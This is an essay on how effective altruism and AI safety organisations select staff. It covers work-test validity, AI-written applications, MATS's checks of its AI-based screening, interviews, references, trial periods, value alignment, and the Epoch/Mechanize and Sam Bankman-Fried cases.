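| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

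Much of the change comes from how researchers correct for range restriction. They can measure job performance only among people who were hired, which may make the correlation look too weak, so they adjust it upwards.

The studies behind the 1998 figure for cognitive tests found an average correlation of 0.28. Correcting for imprecision in supervisors' ratings, which also weakens a correlation, raised it to 0.36. The correction for range restriction then multiplied it by 1.42, giving 0.51.

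To make the second correction, researchers need to know how widely scores varied among all applicants. They usually know this only when the employer tested applicants before hiring. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. These employees' scores vary almost as much as applicants'.

Sackett and colleagues calculated that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of test scores among those hired falls to 60% of the spread among all applicants, which justifies raising the correlation by about two-thirds. If the employer instead hires on something that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the spread usually stays above 90%, and the correction should be around a tenth at most. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues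 left it out where they had no good basis for it and added newer data, which gave a correlation of 0.31 for cognitive tests.

The estimate for work samples fell because it now comes from a newer review of 54 studies, not because a correction for range restriction was removed. Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to make that correction for work samples.

Critics also dispute the 2022 estimates, mainly those for cognitive tests. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski objects that Sackett and colleagues skipped the correction too readily and ignored job complexity. Schmidt and Hunter had reported a validity of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. If that pattern holds, an average over all jobs understates the value of a cognitive test for choosing researchers. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) still defend the tests.

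Sackett and colleagues replied to similar criticism in a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). They argued that a large correction would be right only if employers had typically hired a tenth or fewer of their applicants using a method that correlated above 0.7 with the test. They thought this implausible for the average study. They also cited a review of 113 studies from this century that put the validity of cognitive tests at only 0.23.

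An employer that uses several methods can largely avoid this dispute. On the revised figures, a combination of six common methods has a validity of 0.61, and dropping the cognitive test lowers it by 0.05, to 0.56. On the old figures, dropping the test would have lowered validity by 0.20. Cognitive tests also have the largest gap between Black and white candidates' average scores of any method in the review, which is a reason to leave them out when other methods work about as well.

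The best choice of test may differ for junior candidates. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills, while cognitive tests have long been strong predictors of how well people learn in training. A reasoning test such as MATS's 20-minute one therefore makes more sense for selecting fellows than for hiring an experienced finance lead.

The new validity estimate for work samples, 0.33, is still high enough to justify using them. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that in professional and managerial jobs, one standard deviation of performance is worth about 48% of average output. If 50 people take a work test with a validity of 0.33, the top scorer can be expected to produce about 36% more than the average applicant. With the 1998 validity estimate, the expected gain would have been 58%. Both validity estimates are averages over very different employers, and a badly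 designed test will do worse. The validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so the quality of the method can matter more than the choice of method.

### Applications written with AI

AI has made written applications easier to produce and harder to interpret. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. The researchers examined 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs and measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job advertisement.

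Before the tool arrived, people whose letters closely matched the job were more likely to hear back. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores from past jobs on the site, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers, although they found no change in overall hiring or wages. If AI safety employers respond in the same way, they will rely more on former mentors and mutual acquaintances, and outsiders will find it even harder to get hired.

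Employers also have more applications to read. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 LinkedIn report that applications had risen by 45% in a year. MATS had about twice as many applicants in summer 2026 as three cohorts earlier, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, though the programme had also become better known.

Many MATS applicants seem to have used AI in their applications. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). The software flagged about half of the answers to questions about technical governance and 22% of the answers to the most widely answered question. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answer to that question was flagged and 9.7% of the others.

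MATS can't tell whether reviewers marked people down for using AI or for giving worse answers. The AI-detection software also makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI only to correct their English. MATS is considering a clearer policy, which would at least let applicants know what AI use it allows.

Mieux Donner lets candidates use AI and judges the result. It first put each question to the leading models and set its marking so that a typical ChatGPT answer scored about 5 out of 10. It looked for questions the models answered badly. For example, they often treated all donations as equally good, which a charity that recommends particular charities can't accept. Candidates who gave a model Mieux Donner's website and precise instructions could do well.

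The charity deducted points for obvious copying. About one application in six showed signs of unedited AI text. None of the 7 people who pasted in an unchanged answer passed, and only 2 of the 16 who closely followed an AI model's structure did. Of the 43 people with just an awkward phrase or two, 16 (37%) passed, not far below the overall rate of 45%.

This approach suits jobs in which the new hire will use AI anyway, but it needs constant upkeep. Newer models became able to answer some of the charity's questions between rounds, and it now advises testing every question again the day before launch. The charity expects it to become harder to find tasks that a talented person can do in 30 minutes but AI cannot.

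MATS tried to measure applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate an imaginary line of research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people, of whom MATS flagged 24 for misusing AI. These 24 averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 55 people in the top group, who averaged 64.4. Mentors ranked 26 of the 55 but only 3 of the 24. Anyone who misused AI undetected would probably have looked like one of the best candidates. An employer that wants to know what people can do unaided needs to watch them work for at least part of the test.

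### Screening with AI

AI screening is attractive because it can quickly apply the same criteria to 2,000 applications. It is less clear whether it picks the right people. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for a body of evidence on newer methods such as automated scoring of essays.

MATS has published the most detailed checks in this field. It compared applicants' scores with mentors' choices because the summer fellows had only just started and nobody could judge their work yet. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares pairs of applicants on the experimental track, one ranked by a mentor and one not ranked by any. The ranked applicant had the higher score in 82% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But many applicants never reached a mentor because their scores were low, so this result partly reflects the screen's own decisions. Among applicants whom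 mentors could consider, the figure was 68%, which is useful but far from decisive.

MATS also compared the scores with results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.05. Only 87 people took the test, and all had already passed earlier stages, so range restriction may have lowered the correlation.

Applicants who advanced by special routes give some idea of whom the main score misses. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who fell short on that score but advanced because they were in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked 5 of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers among those who advanced normally.

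Another 23 applicants had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. The screen passed 9 of them and rejected 14. Mentors ranked 5 of the 9 and 8 of the 14, so the screen's result made no difference to whether mentors ranked these applicants. Most of the 8 probably got in through Nanda's own process, and a mentor who has already taught someone knows far more about them than an application can show. These groups are tiny, but the screen did reject people whom mentors wanted.

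In *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, MATS suggests a firm cut-off to remove the lowest-scoring 30% to 40% of people who reach the mentors, arguing that they have almost no chance, but its figures don't support this. Mentors ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth by score, 30% in the third tenth and 2% in the fourth. A cut-off at 40% would have removed 33 of the 130 people mentors ranked. Many of these low scorers probably came in by the special routes, so a cut-off might do little harm if those routes stayed open.

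A language model also recommended whether each applicant should advance to each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream. Mentors ranked the applicant in 257 of these pairings, and the model had recommended advancing the applicant in 251 of those (98%). But it recommended advancing the applicant in 91% of all pairings, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of the ranked pairings.

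The strength of the recommendation was more informative. Mentors ranked 5.9% of the applicants whom the model strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended and less than 1% of those it advised rejecting. Mentors could see these recommendations, which may have influenced their rankings. The comparison also excludes everyone who never reached the mentors, so it can't be used to estimate how many good applicants the earlier screens rejected.

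The same problem arises when employers use AI to search for candidates. De Santis writes in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the organisation's headhunting service uses an AI system to search a database of more than 16,000 people for each vacancy, and a human headhunter then refines the list. In one recent quarter the service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. The headhunter can remove an unsuitable name but is unlikely to notice a suitable one that the AI missed. For a few vacancies each quarter, the headhunter could search the database by hand first, then check how many of the best candidates they found are also on the AI's list.

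## Interviews, references and trial periods

Usually only a few applicants remain after the work tests, so an employer can spend hours or even months on each. Open Philanthropy spent months on its remaining applicants when hiring research analysts in 2018, and later published an unusually frank account of how it went.

### Three months to decide

The foundation wanted generalist analysts to evaluate past grants and examine the reasoning behind its choice of causes. According to Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and finally a three-month trial at the office.

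The foundation invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 started that September. It gave them a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and promised three months' severance to anyone who didn't get an offer. Nearly all evaluated the likely impact of the foundation's farm animal welfare grants, and each did at least one other project closer to their specialism. Four of the 12 got jobs, and a fifth person got one without a trial because their work tests were outstanding.

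More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the foundation's aims. But the assessors usually didn't feel they could judge a candidate well until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could do so in much less than four to six weeks, even after fixing the problems they had noticed.

Some of that delay came from the job rather than the candidates. The foundation had done little of this work before, so it had few training materials and no finished examples to show trialists, who were unsure what a good evaluation looked like or how anyone would judge theirs. An employer hiring for a well-established job would probably need less time. The assessors' confidence also doesn't prove that they chose correctly, and Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people they turned down could do very well at the foundation later.

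The work tests had a similar problem. Those borrowed from GiveWell, which had refined them over years, seemed fair and reliable but didn't closely resemble the job. A new test that imitated a grant investigation was more relevant, but it may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. The foundation's figures on where its best applicants came from may partly reflect that advantage.

| Group | Heard of the job through several of the foundation's existing contacts | Might not have applied without personal encouragement |
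|---|---|---|
| 58 best performers on the work tests | 90% | 26% |
| 17 people invited to the trial | at least 10 | 7 |
| 5 people hired | at least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from approaches to strangers. This doesn't show that recruiting through networks works better, because Muehlhauser doesn't give the same percentages for all applicants. If 90% of all applicants also came through existing contacts, those with contacts did no better than anyone else. The last column is more useful to an employer deciding whether to write to promising people, though "might" here means that Muehlhauser put the chance at 25% or more. If the chance was exactly 25% for each person, encouragement would account for fewer than one of the five hires.

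Muehlhauser did not expect to run another trial on this scale soon. The trialists had found it more stressful than the foundation realised, and some tasks were frustrating and revealed little. The foundation planned to try out far fewer people each year and tailor each trial to the person.

Coefficient Giving's standard hiring process no longer includes trials. For most roles, it now lists an application, a first screen, one or two paid work tests, interviews, reference checks and an offer. A single test can take five hours, and marking a whole round of them can take a week, according to *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). The foundation now also spreads this effort over more vacancies. In its 2026 search for grantmakers, described in *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, candidates could name every team that interested them, go through one process and learn in the final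 stages which team they might join.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team can still observe people for months through MATS fellowships. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows can work as junior grantmakers and help lead grant investigations. A fellowship lasts nearly as long as the 2018 trial did, but fellows don't take part expecting a job at the end.

### Should every candidate get the same questions?

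In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025), Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired staff and assessed grants in the movement for more than ten years, defends unstructured interviews. She argues that an interviewer with a fixed list of questions can't pursue an unexpected strength or weakness. Candidates also raise different doubts. One may have written a brilliant work test very slowly, while another wrote a quick one with a strange conclusion. She likes the university philosophy interview, in which the interviewer keeps probing the candidate's argument to see how they reason.

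A commenter who also hires people replied that structure doesn't rule out follow-up questions, and that the important thing is to collect enough evidence on the same abilities for every candidate to compare them. The commenter finds structured interviews very boring, and suspects that interviewers are biased towards whatever is pleasant for them. Nearly all of the commenter's most successful hires came from a well-designed process, and the exceptions were people the commenter had already worked with extensively.

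On average, the research supports the commenter, since structured interviews have about twice the validity of unstructured ones (0.42 against 0.19). Varying the questions makes some interviews harder than others, which adds noise. If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, and varying the questions adds random differences equal to half the variance of the original scores, validity falls to about 0.34. The tailored questions then have to reveal enough extra about the candidates to make up the difference.

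Hutchinson's examples are better than that average suggests, because they resemble work samples. A candidate in a philosophy interview is doing philosophy. 80,000 Hours gives would-be careers advisers a two-hour test, mostly a call with a staff member about people the candidate might advise. Hutchinson once assessed a therapist for a grant by talking through some typical problems to see how the therapist would handle them. These cases support using realistic tasks done in conversation, which an employer can also plan and score.

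The commenter's own record is weak evidence, because someone who uses a designed process for nearly every hire will get nearly all their successes and failures from it. To compare the two methods, the commenter would need to know the share of hires that worked out under each.

Even structured interviews add little when they repeat earlier stages. When the Effective Altruism Foundation hired an operations analyst and a research analyst in 2018, it gave each remaining candidate two 45-minute structured interviews and concluded that the interviews had added little. The application form had already asked 13 long questions, mostly about past behaviour, and the work tests had covered the skills. The foundation considered using future interviews to assess what writing can't show, such as how someone reasons on the spot.

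Draganov and Robertson (2026), in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, report something similar from Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that hired seven researchers at once. Draganov thought the work test and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the full process. The interviews mainly helped judge whether people would fit in. The team was only four months old, so this was an early impression.

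Several people in the discussion of Hutchinson's post favoured mixing standard questions with ones specific to the candidate. In a 45-minute interview, for example, the employer could spend 30 minutes on questions that everyone gets and 15 on whatever the candidate's earlier work left unclear. The interviewer would score the same abilities in both parts, preferably before hearing what colleagues thought.

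### What a reference can tell an employer

A referee may have watched a candidate work for years, which no interview or trial can match. The Effective Altruism Foundation said references can "mimic a longer trial" with very little effort. None of its reference calls decided whether it hired someone, but they helped it better understand each person's strengths and weaknesses.

How much an employer learns from a reference depends on how closely the referee saw the candidate's work, how many comparable people they have known and how frankly they speak. Suppose half of an employer's finalists are suited to the job, so that each has a 50% chance of being suitable before any references are taken. The table shows how much three imaginary referees would change that estimate.

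| Referee | Praises suited people | Praises unsuited people | Chance candidate is suited after praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who likes all students | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Friend from the same laboratory | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Frank former manager | 85% | 20% | 81% | 16% |

The professor's praise is almost uninformative, because nearly everyone gets it. Criticism from any of the three is informative, but the professor criticises only 6% of people, while the manager criticises 48%. The employer therefore usually learns far more from the manager.

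The friend has a conflict of interest. Hutchinson thinks employers are wrong to exclude people with such conflicts altogether, because those who know a candidate best often like them or stand to gain from their success. She once worked for an organisation that barred departing staff from helping to choose their replacements, although they knew more about the job than anyone. She advises using what people with conflicts of interest say but giving it less weight. In the table, that is right for the friend's praise but wrong for the friend's criticism, which is the most damaging of all. If the referee were a rival who wanted the candidate to fail, it would be right for the criticism and wrong for the praise.

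An employer has to know a referee's habits to make this kind of adjustment. Hutchinson therefore looks for people who have worked with both her and the candidate, since she knows how good their judgement is and how effusive they tend to be. When the referee is a stranger, the employer can ask for comparisons, since even a professor who calls every student brilliant can't honestly rank them all near the top. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's script for these calls, the employer asks what the person worked on, what they struggled with, how they would score out of ten, and whether they were among the top 5% of people the referee had worked with at that organisation.

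Some employers that MATS Research interviewed wanted fellowships to standardise references by having each mentor fill in the same form on a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. The form would help fellows whose mentors are not personal friends of the employer. But mentors want their fellows to find work, so they would probably give higher marks once jobs depended on the form. Asking mentors to rank a fellow against everyone they have supervised would make it harder to inflate the marks.

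### Calling people the candidate did not name

Candidates will mostly choose referees who admire them, so employers also ask people the candidate didn't name. Hutchinson calls these informal references very useful. The commenter who defended structured interviews agrees, but has noticed informal references becoming more common and now turns down most requests for them, usually asking the employer to get the candidate's consent first.

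The commenter has received such calls about people they were managing at the time. Those people had often mentioned that they were looking for another job. If they hadn't, the call would have revealed their job search to their boss. With five finalists for one post, at least four run that risk without getting the job.

A refusal to comment can mislead too. Someone dismissed from a job may be covered by an agreement that bans criticism. A former colleague bound by that agreement can't disclose it, and the employer may wrongly take the silence as a bad sign. Employers should treat a refusal to comment as uninformative.

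There may also be legal limits. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, published draft guidance for employers, *Recruitment and selection* (2023). According to a summary, *Data protection in recruitment*, employers should consider whether it is fair to get information about candidates from other sources, and should usually vet only the person they are offering the job. That advice would be hard to reconcile with discreet calls about every promising applicant. Because this was a draft, British employers should check the current version.

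Employers can ask for references too early, even from people the candidate has named. One reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's account said that early requests had put them off applying for jobs, because they didn't want to trouble their referees often. Another pointed out that academics expect such requests and keep letters on file, so repeated references are little extra work for them. The foundation had called referees during the trial week and was considering doing so earlier. One commenter suggested calling them just before deciding whom to invite to a trial. An hour of calls at that stage might spare both sides an unnecessary trial week.

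An employer can ask permission to seek informal references and still get most of their value. The application form can say that the employer may speak to people other than the named referees, but only about finalists, and let applicants list anyone it must not contact. Some candidates will use the list to block an honest critic. The employer can limit this by asking to speak to the candidate's last two managers, waiting to contact the current one until it has made a conditional offer. *Who*, a hiring guide that Hutchinson recommends, suggests telling candidates in advance that the employer will call their boss, because they then answer interview questions more accurately.

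### How long a trial should last

Trials vary from hours to months:

- For its last assessment, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, uses a paid task of 5 to 10 hours and marks it anonymously.
- Giving What We Can's *Hiring retrospective* describes an 11-hour trial for 5 of about 145 applicants to a communications job. Two of the five reached the final interview.
- METR's *Careers* page lists an in-person trial of about two days. An earlier METR page, from soon after it took that name, described the last stage as usually a trial of a few weeks.
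- At ARC, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, most staff first came as visiting researchers, typically for 10 weeks. People can apply directly for permanent posts, but the requirements are much higher.

Other organisations hire without a trial period. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, advertised a contract role for an engineer. The selection process was to be a three-hour work test and several short interviews. A contract is easier to end than a permanent job, so Apollo had less reason to insist on a trial. Instead of a trial, Mieux Donner gave each of 27 candidates a working session with its director, which took about 70 minutes.

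Some of the employers that MATS interviewed found even a three-month fellowship too short, while others suggested four-week trials used purely for hiring, which would screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. Shortening 12 weeks to 4 only triples the number of people a supervisor can see. Seeing four or five times as many would also require spending 25% to 40% less time on each person every week, which might be possible if nobody expected a finished paper.

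The table estimates the cost of a trial at the pay Coefficient Giving advertised in 2026. The estimate is based on an assumed salary of $170,000 a year for the candidate and $250,000 for the supervisor. It also assumes that the supervisor spends five hours a week on the candidate, plus ten hours preparing the trial and making the decision. Travel, housing and benefits are not included.

| Length of trial | Supervisor's hours per person | Cost per person | People assessed in 300 supervisor hours |
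|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12 | $2,800 | 25 |
| 1 week | 15 | $5,100 | 20 |
| 4 weeks | 30 | $17,000 | 10 |
| 3 months | 75 | $52,000 | 4 |

On these assumptions, repeating the 2018 trial would cost about $620,000 for 12 people, plus another $340,000 in severance for the eight who left, or roughly $240,000 for each of the four hired. Useful work done during the trial would offset part of this, though less than usual if nearly everyone is evaluating the same grants.

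A longer trial is worth the extra time only if it is more accurate. Suppose 60% of the people who reach this stage are suited to the job, and a four-week trial judges 70% of people correctly while a three-month one judges 80% correctly. With 300 supervisor hours, the employer could put ten people through the short trial and pass 4.2 suited people and 1.2 unsuited ones on average. With the same hours, it could put four people through the long trial and pass 1.9 suited and 0.3 unsuited. If the employer has posts for everyone who passes, the short trial is better unless a bad hire does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a good hire does good.

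The accuracy figures are invented, and the real ones must depend on what the employer wants to find out. Two days are probably enough to see whether someone writes clearly, asks for help when stuck and gets on with the team. A trial can show whether a researcher will abandon a failing idea only if it lasts long enough for an idea to fail. The Effective Altruism Foundation found a one-week trial very useful for assessing four candidates, but thought a longer one would be more like normal work.

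### Pay, and who can't take part

Some candidates suspect that employers use real tasks in trials to get free work. A doctoral student in history wrote *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor* after doing unpaid tasks in more than half of the hiring processes where they got past the first stage. One task was to choose speakers for a panel, and another was to plan how to manage a research unit. The student had no evidence that anyone used the results, and several employers replied that they always paid for longer tests. Rethink Priorities sets only questions that it has already researched, so that it can't benefit from the answers. This works for a standard test, but people in a trial often do work the organisation needs. The employer should then pay them and tell them beforehand how it will use the work.

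Paying candidates for a trial doesn't help those who can't take the time off. After the Effective Altruism Foundation suggested letting candidates choose between a one-week and a four-week trial, a reader objected that few employers give staff four weeks off to try another job, so most candidates would have to resign for about an even chance of being hired. Those who chose one week would have less time to prove themselves. In the 2018 round, two-thirds of the trialists left without a job, although the severance gave them three months to find one.

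Muehlhauser reported that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew from that round, and thought the demanding process might have driven away fewer good people than the foundation had feared. The figure excludes everyone who read the advertisement and never applied. It could also hide losses at the trial stage. Five of the 17 people invited to the trial did not join it, and one of them may have been the person hired without it. If the other four declined, they would be under 1% of several hundred applicants but almost a quarter of those invited, the people the foundation most wanted to see.

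Visa rules exclude other candidates. About 40% of the 2018 applicants, and 30% of the 58 who did best on the work tests, needed a visa to work in the United States. CEA says that visa rules sometimes prevent it from paying candidates who travel to Britain for even a short trial, and METR gives a similar warning with its offer to pay for trials. A remote trial avoids the journey but is harder to run. The Effective Altruism Foundation allowed one mainly because it already knew how well the candidate got on with the team, and it still found close supervision difficult.

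Parents of young children and other carers might be able to arrange two days away but not three months in another city, even with their rent paid. An employer could spread an 11-hour trial over several evenings for them, or skip it if a manager who supervised the candidate for two years can answer the same questions.

An employer can instead make the offer first and use a probation period, as Mieux Donner does with its permanent contracts. The new hire still has to leave their old job and could lose the new one. But the employer has chosen them for the post and isn't comparing them with 11 other people working alongside them.

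## Judging values, integrity and the risk of harm

A work test or trial shows how well someone does a job while the employer is watching. Many jobs in this field also give people money to spend, junior staff to manage or access to officials, so an employer has to decide whether to trust a new hire with these. "Trust" can mean at least four things.

| Kind of trust | What the employer wants to know | Useful evidence | What people mistake for it |
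|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can they do the work? | Work tests, past results, former managers | Confidence |
| Shared aims | Would they pursue the organisation's goals without being told to? | Past choices that cost them something | Knowing the right people and jargon |
| Honesty | Do they tell the truth when it hurts them? | Their past claims, checked against records | Devotion to a good cause |
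| Restraint with power | Do they treat people fairly and accept limits when they could ignore them? | Former subordinates, and how they reacted to controls | Good manners towards senior people |

A brilliant researcher may lie about results, and a devoted campaigner may bully staff. But employers who trust a candidate in one respect easily come to trust them in others, because evidence about different qualities tends to come together. A referee who would "trust her with anything" has probably seen her do good work and enjoyed her company, but may never have seen her handle money.

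Hiring rounds also produce much more evidence about competence and aims than about honesty and restraint. A candidate taking a work test has no subordinates to mistreat and no losses to hide, so evidence about honesty and restraint has to come mostly from the candidate's past, especially from people who worked under them. An employer can ask referees about each kind of trust separately, and ask what they saw. If a referee never saw the candidate manage anyone, the employer should leave that answer blank rather than count it in the candidate's favour.

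### Screening for shared aims

Value alignment matters most when an employer can check neither a person's decisions nor their results, because it then has to rely on the person wanting the right things. Suppose a grantmaker investigates 60 proposals a year and their manager has time to review six properly. The other 54 decisions depend on what the grantmaker thinks is worth funding. In many jobs an employer could correct bad choices later by looking at the results, but a grant for policy work may take years to affect a law, and even then nobody can be sure which of a dozen groups made the difference.

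Carla Zoe Cremer, who had known the movement since 2015, acknowledged in 2020 that people who agree work together faster. But she couldn't find a definition of "value-aligned", a phrase the movement's central organisations often used. In their writing it could mean supporting effective altruism, sharing a worldview or working on the most important problems. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* goes further and argues that it usually means accepting a particular set of philosophical, political and methodological views, rather than dedication to doing good.

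Cremer worried mainly about conformity. A group that hires people who agree with it will share blind spots, and nobody inside will find outsiders' criticism plausible enough to look into. She pointed to a 2019 survey in which 81% of the movement's members favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Among professional philosophers, the figure was about 23%. She acknowledged that the members might be right, but thought selection or groupthink could also explain the gap.

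She also thought that members deferred too much to a few leaders with a reputation for great intelligence. Members who are puzzled by a leader's decision can't easily tell whether they disagree with it or don't understand it, and they risk looking slow if they object. The same leaders influence who gets jobs and grants, so their mistakes may go uncorrected.

The signals are also easy to imitate. Cremer described a typical member who uses certain words, reads certain blogs and has certain mannerisms. An ambitious applicant can pick these up in a few weeks, while someone who cares just as much but has spent ten years in a health ministry will sound like an outsider. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, written by a recruiter who has helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations, reports that employers rely heavily on referrals and on signs of context and alignment.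 An animal welfare group may read a lot into whether a candidate comes from Direct Action Everywhere, which is known for confrontational protest, or from the Shrimp Welfare Project. The recruiter is not convinced that such clues deserve much weight.

Cremer said her evidence was mostly her own experience, and she accepted that too much disagreement can also make a group dysfunctional. She wanted the movement to define value alignment and work out how much of it is useful. An employer can do this for a single job. A finance lead has to care that the charity's money goes where donors intended, and a grantmaker has to care more about whether a grant reduces a risk than about being popular with grantees, but neither needs to be a consequentialist.

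The employer can then test for that aim. It could give candidates for a grantmaking job a renewal request from a well-liked group whose work seems to achieve little, and see whether they are willing to turn it down and how they explain the decision. It could also ask candidates which of the organisation's assumptions is most likely to be wrong. Someone who has only learned the vocabulary will find that harder to answer than someone who has thought about the problem, and the employer may also learn something from the answers.

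### Aligned juniors and experienced outsiders

Employers often can't find one person with both experience and shared aims. Critics have complained that AI policy grantmakers have little hands-on experience of political advocacy. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek asked an AI governance grantmaker why funders hire this way. The grantmaker gave three reasons.

The grantmaker said that a senior person in AI safety usually gives up too much valuable work by moving into grantmaking. Funders therefore tend to choose between inexperienced people who share their aims and experienced people from outside the community, who do not always do well in the role. Since value alignment and initiative don't depend on experience, the grantmaker thought it was usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. Advocacy experience teaches less than people expect, because advocates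 rarely find out which of their actions worked. Experienced advocates often disagree strongly about which ones did.

The last two reasons are hard to reconcile. If advocates learn little from years of work because the feedback is so poor, the grantmakers who fund them should learn even less, since they are a step further from the results. Advocates also learn things without knowing what changed a law, such as how a legislative office works or when a group is exaggerating its access to officials. The grantmaker had also started young, as Zurek discloses, and so was defending a path like their own.

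The argument about the cost of moving senior people is better, but it applies only to full-time posts. A funder could hire the junior grantmaker and pay two or three former legislative staff or campaigners for a few hours on each large proposal. These advisers would supply the experience the grantmaker lacks without controlling the budget, so it would matter less whether they shared all of the funder's aims.

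### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025 the researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. They wanted to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn to do jobs, and eventually to automate the whole economy. Some people in AI safety were angry, because donors worried about AI had helped to pay for Epoch and its former staff were now trying to speed AI up.

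People disagree about whether anyone chose the wrong people. Epoch hired researchers to measure and forecast AI progress, and its work became widely used. If the job required only competence and honesty about data, Epoch chose well. A donor who gave specifically to reduce the risks from AI might still feel that the grant had trained the wrong people. That would be a mistake about aims, arguably made by the donor rather than Epoch.

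It would have been easy to find out what the founders thought. Barnett, for example, had published an essay in 2023 arguing against an indefinite pause in AI development. A funder that cared could have read such essays, or asked Epoch's staff what they would do if they left. But people change their minds, and someone answering honestly in 2022 might not have foreseen starting a company in 2025.

Screening out such people would also have had drawbacks. A forecasting group that hires only people who expect catastrophe will have trouble noticing if it is wrong, which is the danger Cremer described. Epoch's numbers are also more credible to outsiders if people who disagree about the risks produced them together. An organisation that builds safeguards for dangerous models has much more reason to ask about candidates' aims, because a departing employee would know how to get around those safeguards.

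### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with money and staff from the effective altruism movement, and started the exchange FTX in 2019. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had been on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019, and his foundation gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes in 2022.

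In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked Sam Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document prepared for the meeting, described in TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, they accused him of misreporting numbers, failing to tell investors about poor results and dismissing calls for better accounting, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to go, and the executives left with about half of the 30 staff. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded the firm and had previously run CEA, said she resigned partly over risk management and business ethics, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

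TIME's sources say Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to several movement leaders, including the philosopher Will MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. At least three people reportedly warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. None of those who raised concerns said they had warned of a specific crime. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, so a check in 2018 could not have found it.

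MacAskill later gave a different account. He said he had heard that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager, and had understood the split as a dispute about whether the company was well run. The investor closest to the split had kept some money in Alameda. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail. When it and FTX succeeded, MacAskill thought that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of those who left came to think so too, and some traded on FTX or took grants from its foundation.

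The critics had doubted his competence, predicting that the firm would fail, and some had also said that he was dishonest. FTX's success was good evidence against the prediction of failure but hardly any evidence about his honesty, since a dishonest firm can make a lot of money for several years. Former critics were dealing with him again, but this was also weak evidence, because by then he was one of the largest funders in their field.

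Other people confused honesty with shared aims. When Elon Musk asked in 2022 whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" but described only his aims, calling him "Very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well." A researcher later admitted to a similar mistake. The researcher had weighed bad stories heard from friends against signs that Bankman-Fried wanted to do good, and ended up unsure. Both could be true, and someone with good intentions who breaks agreements is still dangerous.

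Ben West, who worked at Alameda for about three months before leaving in the 2018 split, disputed parts of this picture in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023). He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, but Bankman-Fried let him advise prospective staff not to join and paid him for equity they had agreed only informally. West conceded that people could have predicted from Alameda's poor accounts that FTX's would be poor too. He still thought it fragile to rely on noticing warning signs, and preferred checks that happen by default.

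A default check before accepting tens of millions of dollars could have included a confidential call to each executive who left in 2018, with separate questions about Sam Bankman-Fried's competence and honesty. It could also have asked who controlled FTX's customer accounts and what its auditors had examined. The auditors had examined FTX's accounts but not its internal controls. The answers might not have exposed the fraud, but they would have given charities good reason not to spend money before it arrived and leaders reason not to vouch for him.

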